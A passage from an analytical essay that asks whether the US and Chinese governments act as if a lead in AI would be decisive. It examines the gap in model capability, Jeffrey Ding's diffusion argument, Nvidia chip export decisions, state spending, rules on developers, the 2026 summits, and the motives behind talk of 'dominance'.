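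CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to be ahead, so a Chinese reader might distrust it. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is also close to that of the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

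Models were improving quickly, so an eight-month gap meant a large difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten.

The gap also varies by field, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat leading American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which builds the visible part of a website, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best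 American models reached 28.5. It also failed in all 41 tasks to turn a software flaw into full control of the target, which the best models managed in about 20.

### Ding's case for spread over invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that governments should worry less about who has the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that can improve many industries. He argues that a country overtakes its rivals economically by spreading such a technology more widely than they do, and that inventing it or dominating the newest industry matters less.

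Ding's best example is the late nineteenth century. German companies led the world in chemistry and made most of its synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. Europe had better scientists, but the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put machines to work in all kinds of factories. He makes a similar argument about Japan, whose companies did extremely well in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Japan did not overtake the United States, where a wider range of businesses learned to use computers.

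How widely a country uses AI can matter more than how good its AI is. Suppose country A's AI raises output by 10 percent at every company that uses it, and those companies produce a fifth of the economy's output. Country B's AI raises output by only 8 percent, but the companies using it produce half of the economy's output. Total output then rises by 2 percent in country A and 4 percent in country B.

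Ding has also argued that foreigners overrate China because they judge it by papers and patents, where it does well, rather than by how widely its companies use new technology. AI+ looks like an attempt to fix this weakness. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), China has organized its AI around "open development and rapid deployment", while the leading American laboratories have concentrated on expensive frontier models. It is unclear which country Ding's theory now favors. China is installing far more robots, but its companies make much less use of the cloud services through which most businesses get AI.

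The main objection comes from supporters of the dominance doctrine, who expect AI, unlike electricity, to speed up its own improvement. In the example, if A's AI improved enough to raise output by 40 percent while B's still raised it by 8 percent, A would gain 8 percent overall without adding users. A capable system might also speed up its own spread by doing the work of the engineers whom Ding considers so important.

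But B's AI would probably not stay at 8. The objection holds only if the leader improves faster than others can copy it, and the evidence for that is weak so far. If the American lead had been compounding since 2023, the Chinese lag should have grown steadily. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months, CAISI's estimate of eight months in April 2026, and the "up to nine" months in the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) do not show such a trend. Ahmed's headline also attributes the pressure on Chinese laboratories partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Governments and companies can tighten or relax both measures.

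The evidence is not conclusive, because the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If progress became twice as fast, a country that stayed eight months behind would be twice as far behind in ability. These tests also cover only models that outsiders can use, and a company could keep its best system for its own research.

Ding's evidence has limits too. He relies mainly on three industrial revolutions, each of which took decades, and he explains economic growth, not war. A government could accept his whole argument and still fear a rival whose model was much better at breaking into computers.

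The documents include both views of AI leadership. The State Council has goals for both adoption and world-leading technology. The Action Plan calls for both the most powerful systems and faster adoption, without ranking them.

### Which measures have a finish line

A country can meet a target once and for all only if the target is a fixed quantity. The 2017 Plan's industry targets are fixed, and the AI+ percentages would be too if officials settled how to count them. But adoption stops being a useful measure of leadership as it approaches 100 percent. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of organizations already use AI. Once nearly all do, the adoption rate won't show the difference between a company that drafts emails with a chatbot and one that has reorganized its factories.

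A model can lose first place in quality within months. Kimi K3 beat the American leaders at front-end coding in July but was 22nd on Arena's front-end list by late November. The American companies at the top also keep replacing one another. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on October 27, but three weeks later it was behind three other American models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

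A lead in computing power lasts longer than a place on a leaderboard, but it also has to be renewed. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, a country that held half of it and then stopped building would have about 15 percent after one year and less than 5 percent after two, even if every chip still worked. The Commission's two-generation margin in chips also has to be renewed, because both generations move forward whenever the leading factories do.

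A country can have the most AI talent for years while losing its lead. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The size of its workforce made the United States the world's leader, as NSM-25 required, but the country was doing much worse at the memorandum's actual goal of remaining "the most attractive destination for global talent".

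Both governments set official targets for things like industry size, chips, skilled workers and customers, in which a country that has fallen behind can still catch up. None of the targets is an event that would end the contest, such as building the first AI that can do AI research without people. The USCC's proposal to acquire AGI came closest. A government that expected one breakthrough to decide the contest would have good reason to define it and watch for it.

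## Do the governments act as if a lead were decisive?

None of the official targets describes an event that would end the contest, but officials may believe more than they write down, so their conduct is a separate test. A government that thought a lead in AI would settle its contest with a rival would presumably spend on AI in proportion to the stakes, avoid limiting its own developers, and do almost anything to deny the rival key inputs. If Washington and Beijing do not behave this way, neither fully believes that a lead is decisive.

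Officials who saw only a one in ten chance that a lead would be decisive would still have reason to make large sacrifices to stop a rival from gaining it. If they make only small sacrifices, they must either think the chance is very small or doubt that a particular measure, such as a chip ban, would change who gains the lead.

### American chip sales since January 2025

The United States can withhold advanced chips more easily than any other input. Biden's export controls allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it designed to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted those sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration then allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure in the export rules.

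| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington halts sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | It lets them resume |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, but not sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 applications one by one; the chips pass through the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff |
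| May and August 2026 | Trump approves action against companies suspected of diverting chips to China; the Commerce Department does not carry it out |
| November 5, 2026 | Trump approves action a third time |
| November 16, 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China |

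The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the office that enforces export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

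Caputo and Curi (2026), who interviewed six people briefed on the discussions, report the three approvals in 2026 in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted to act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that this would "start a trade war with China". Trump sided with the majority, but six days later nothing had happened. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

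The rule that finally came out on November 16 covers data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies based in China. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that suppliers now need a license if such a data center has more than 12 million units of processing power. One H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. This is strict for a government that had been licensing Chinese companies to buy H200s by the thousand. But the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and existing data centers have 90 days to get a license.

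The rule also followed a scandal, which makes it weaker evidence of a considered theory about AI. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Unusually, the Commerce Department attached a note saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

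Trump's explanation for the earlier delay reveals more than the rule does about how he sees the chips. He said that acting against Megaspeed could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). He described the dispute between his secretaries as a choice between not insulting China and doing "what you have to do", and added, "You can't say either is wrong or right" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, 2026). He probably would not have said this if he thought the chips might decide which country prevailed.

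A better defense of the sales is that denying China chips "at almost any cost" can defeat its own purpose. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that American companies need for magnets, weapons and electronics, and it suspended them after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. If China can slow American industry in return, even a government that believed in a decisive lead might sell some chips to keep its supply of rare earths. So the first premise is too strong, but a weaker version still holds. A government that believed in a decisive lead would at least treat the sales as a painful concession, and Trump did not.

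He still withheld the newest chips, which left China about two generations behind the best on sale. That gap is close to the "sliding scale" lead that Sullivan had rejected in 2022 as too small. Bessent, who had pushed for the November rule, did not object to this part of the policy. Within days of the rule, he said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

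### The chips China did not take

Chinese companies are short of computing power, yet their government has kept out most of the chips the US has licensed for export to them. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. A year later, deliveries of the H200 were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Chinese officials let in the first H200s in August 2026, case by case.

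AsiaOne reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Together they match the processing power of four million H20s. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why the company had stopped shipping, but Beijing's import restrictions are one obvious reason.

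If Chinese leaders thought the next two or three years would decide the contest, they would want those chips in use immediately, whoever made them. Instead they accepted slower progress now to give Chinese chipmakers a market in which to grow. Waldvogel and colleagues quote Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the more influential people in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia altogether.

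But Beijing gave up less than the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong suggest. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese company can train a model just as well on chips in Malaysia. So officials were protecting the home market for Chinese chips while leaving companies another way to get computing power. Washington then moved to restrict that as well.

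China's willingness to let its companies release strong models openly also suggests that it does not treat a lead as decisive. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone, including the Pentagon, can download them. A government that expected the best model to decide the contest would surely stop this. But China's models are behind the American ones overall, so for now publishing them gives away little that American companies lack. The policy would be much stronger evidence if it continued after China took a clear lead.

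### What the two governments spend

At the height of the Apollo program in 1966, NASA received more than 4 percent of the American federal budget. The same share today would be about $300 billion a year. The Commission asked for $32 billion a year for nonmilitary AI research, less than half a percent of the budget, and Congress provided less. Lawmakers also ignored the USCC's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

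Federal spending is weak evidence of whether Washington thinks a lead would be decisive, because private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. That is nearly as much in one year as the whole Apollo program, at no cost to the Treasury. A president who believed in a decisive lead could reasonably leave the spending to investors and concentrate on permits and electricity, as the Action Plan does. A government takeover of the leading laboratories would be a clearer sign of that belief, but none has happened.

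China's government pays for more of its AI industry directly. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), and in early 2025 an AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Both will invest over many years, and together they come to less than a sixth of the $360 billion that China spent on high-speed railways in a decade. But they leave out a great deal of other support, including loans from state banks, local funds, cheap power and whatever the army spends, and no outsider has a reliable total. The visible spending looks more like support for a favored industry than a response to a national emergency.

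### Limits on developers

On regulation, the American record fits a belief in a decisive lead fairly well. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These are real burdens, but the companies agreed to them, and the accord is not a law.

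Reuters also quoted Trump in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him there as opposing "any form of robust regulation", though he also wanted AI's "bad elements" managed carefully.

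According to these remarks, the United States can be only as cautious about AI safety as the race with China allows. By the argument, a president who believed a lead would be decisive would take this position. So would a president who dislikes regulation in any industry, and Trump has cut rules on oil drilling and banking without claiming that either industry would settle a contest between states.

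China, by contrast, has since August 2023 required companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Many must also pass a security assessment and register their models before release. These rules delay Chinese developers, who already trail their US competitors on most measures of model quality. The Party evidently cares more about controlling what chatbots tell people than about releasing models a few months sooner.

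However, limits on AI developers are poor evidence that a government doubts a lead would be decisive. A government that expected AI to become powerful enough to settle the contest might also fear that developers would lose control of it, and want limits for that reason. Tests that slow a laboratory down can also catch a stolen or sabotaged model. China's rules on speech, though, have little to do with loss of control, theft or sabotage.

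### The September summit and the November session

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They did not make clear what would count as an incident or what each must tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

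Officials had already discussed AI once, in the trade consultations just before the summit. China's Commerce Ministry called that the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House promised the next meeting would happen by November.

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would advance at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", with "no illusions" about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

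Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on November 19. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue, and no public report of one had appeared by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised meeting.

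BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on basic safety measures, but Xinhua reports only that Xi called for coordination, so the claim needs better support. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

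The summit is weak evidence of whether either government thinks a lead would be decisive. Talks and a telephone line require little sacrifice, and neither country gave up any chips or models to get them. As with Biden's talks in Geneva, a government that expected total victory might still want a way to prevent an accident before it won. Two countries that agree to exchange testing methods probably expect to live with each other's AI for some time, but the exchange has not yet happened in public.

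### Belief and conduct can come apart

One objection to the whole argument is that the government is divided. Bessent and Lutnick wanted different things, and Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides". If half of an administration thinks a lead is decisive and the other half wants to sell chips, policy will keep reversing, as it did in 2025 and 2026. This explains the reversals well, but the president makes the final decision, and even Bessent was content to allow sales of older chips. The disagreement was mostly about smuggling, rented computing power and the speed of enforcement.

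Governments also fail to act on beliefs they hold sincerely. Many call climate change an existential threat and still subsidize fossil fuels. Trump flew to Beijing for a friendly summit in May 2026 although his science adviser, Kratsios, had alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were stealing advanced American AI on an industrial scale (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). A leader can believe a rival is stealing from his country and still stay cordial to secure a deal. Inconsistent conduct therefore makes it less likely that officials believe a lead would be decisive, but does not rule it out.

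Officials may think that AI will become decisive only in the 2030s and that selling an older chip in 2026 won't affect who leads then. That makes sense only if they expect a sudden breakthrough that depends little on earlier systems. The usual argument for a decisive lead is that small advantages compound, and anyone who accepts it should worry more than others about early computing power.

Nvidia argues that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent and stops it from developing alternatives. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this. If that were right, a government could sell chips because it wanted a lasting lead. Nvidia profits from the theory, which is a reason to check it but not to reject it.

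The theory holds only if China keeps buying and the slower growth of its chip industry is worth more to the United States than the models that Chinese companies train on the chips in the meantime. Beijing's restrictions undermine the first condition. The second depends on how long the contest lasts. Over fifteen years, a stunted Chinese chip industry could be worth a lot to Washington. But if AI will decide everything within three years, China would get the computing power in time to use it, before its dependence could help the United States. The best defense of the chip sales therefore assumes a long competition, which fits poorly with the belief it was meant to support, that a lead in AI would be decisive.

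Neither government has acted as if the next few years would settle the competition. This is evidence against an urgent belief in a decisive lead, but weaker evidence against a vague one, because either government might still suspect that something in the 2030s could settle it.

### Why officials talk this way

If the governments only weakly believe that a lead would be decisive, their language needs another explanation. Researchers have studied the effects of race language more than the reasons officials use it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, running one, and somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make rivals more suspicious. The paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to expect these effects but does not measure them.

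In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence does not support the popular picture of two governments racing toward superintelligence for a decisive advantage, especially in China's case, and that this picture could help cause such a race. The Chinese texts and the chips in Hong Kong fit his view. The American record is more mixed, since some officials clearly wanted to cut China off.

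*Mainframes* (2020), a CSET study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues, analyzed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number that framed AI as a competition rose because people were writing more about AI in general, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The study covered articles, not government documents, and it predates the American turn to "dominance", so it cannot show whether officials have since become more attached to the idea.

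In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive. They interpreted the strategies partly as attempts to bring about the future the documents describe by attracting money and attention to it. France and Germany did so even though they had no prospect of dominating the world through AI, so dramatic language in a strategy is weak evidence that its drafters expect a decisive lead.

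The simplest motive for dominance language is to win funding. The Commission made its claim about a "much larger game" while asking for tens of billions of dollars. This motive explains much less about Trump's orders, in which he asks Congress for little new money and mostly rearranges what agencies already do.

For those, the wish to block regulation is a better explanation. Trump's December 2025 order used the race with adversaries to justify challenging state AI laws, and Sacks used it again in July 2026 after Kimi K3 came out. When the United States was comfortably ahead, officials wanted light regulation to keep the lead, and when China seemed to be catching up, they wanted it to avoid losing the lead. Both positions are consistent with a close race, but because officials reached the same conclusion from opposite facts, the race is probably not what led them to it.

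The aim of directing officials explains dominance language in the widest range of texts. The State Council wrote its 2017 Plan for mayors and ministries who needed to know what their superiors wanted, and Hegseth used his AI strategy to demand that Pentagon offices buy software faster. Ball, too, took dominance as an instruction when he drafted the Action Plan. Officials can pass on a single large word more easily than a careful estimate of what a lead is worth. The aim of directing them also explains why nobody defined dominance, since a definition would have given every agency something to argue about.

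Deterrence is the least convincing of the motives. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten some consequence, and none of the orders includes such a threat with its promise of dominance. The promises are more likely to provoke China than to deter it. Chinese leaders responded to American pressure by working harder at self-reliance, and a rival who took the talk literally might even strike first, as Katzke and Futerman feared.
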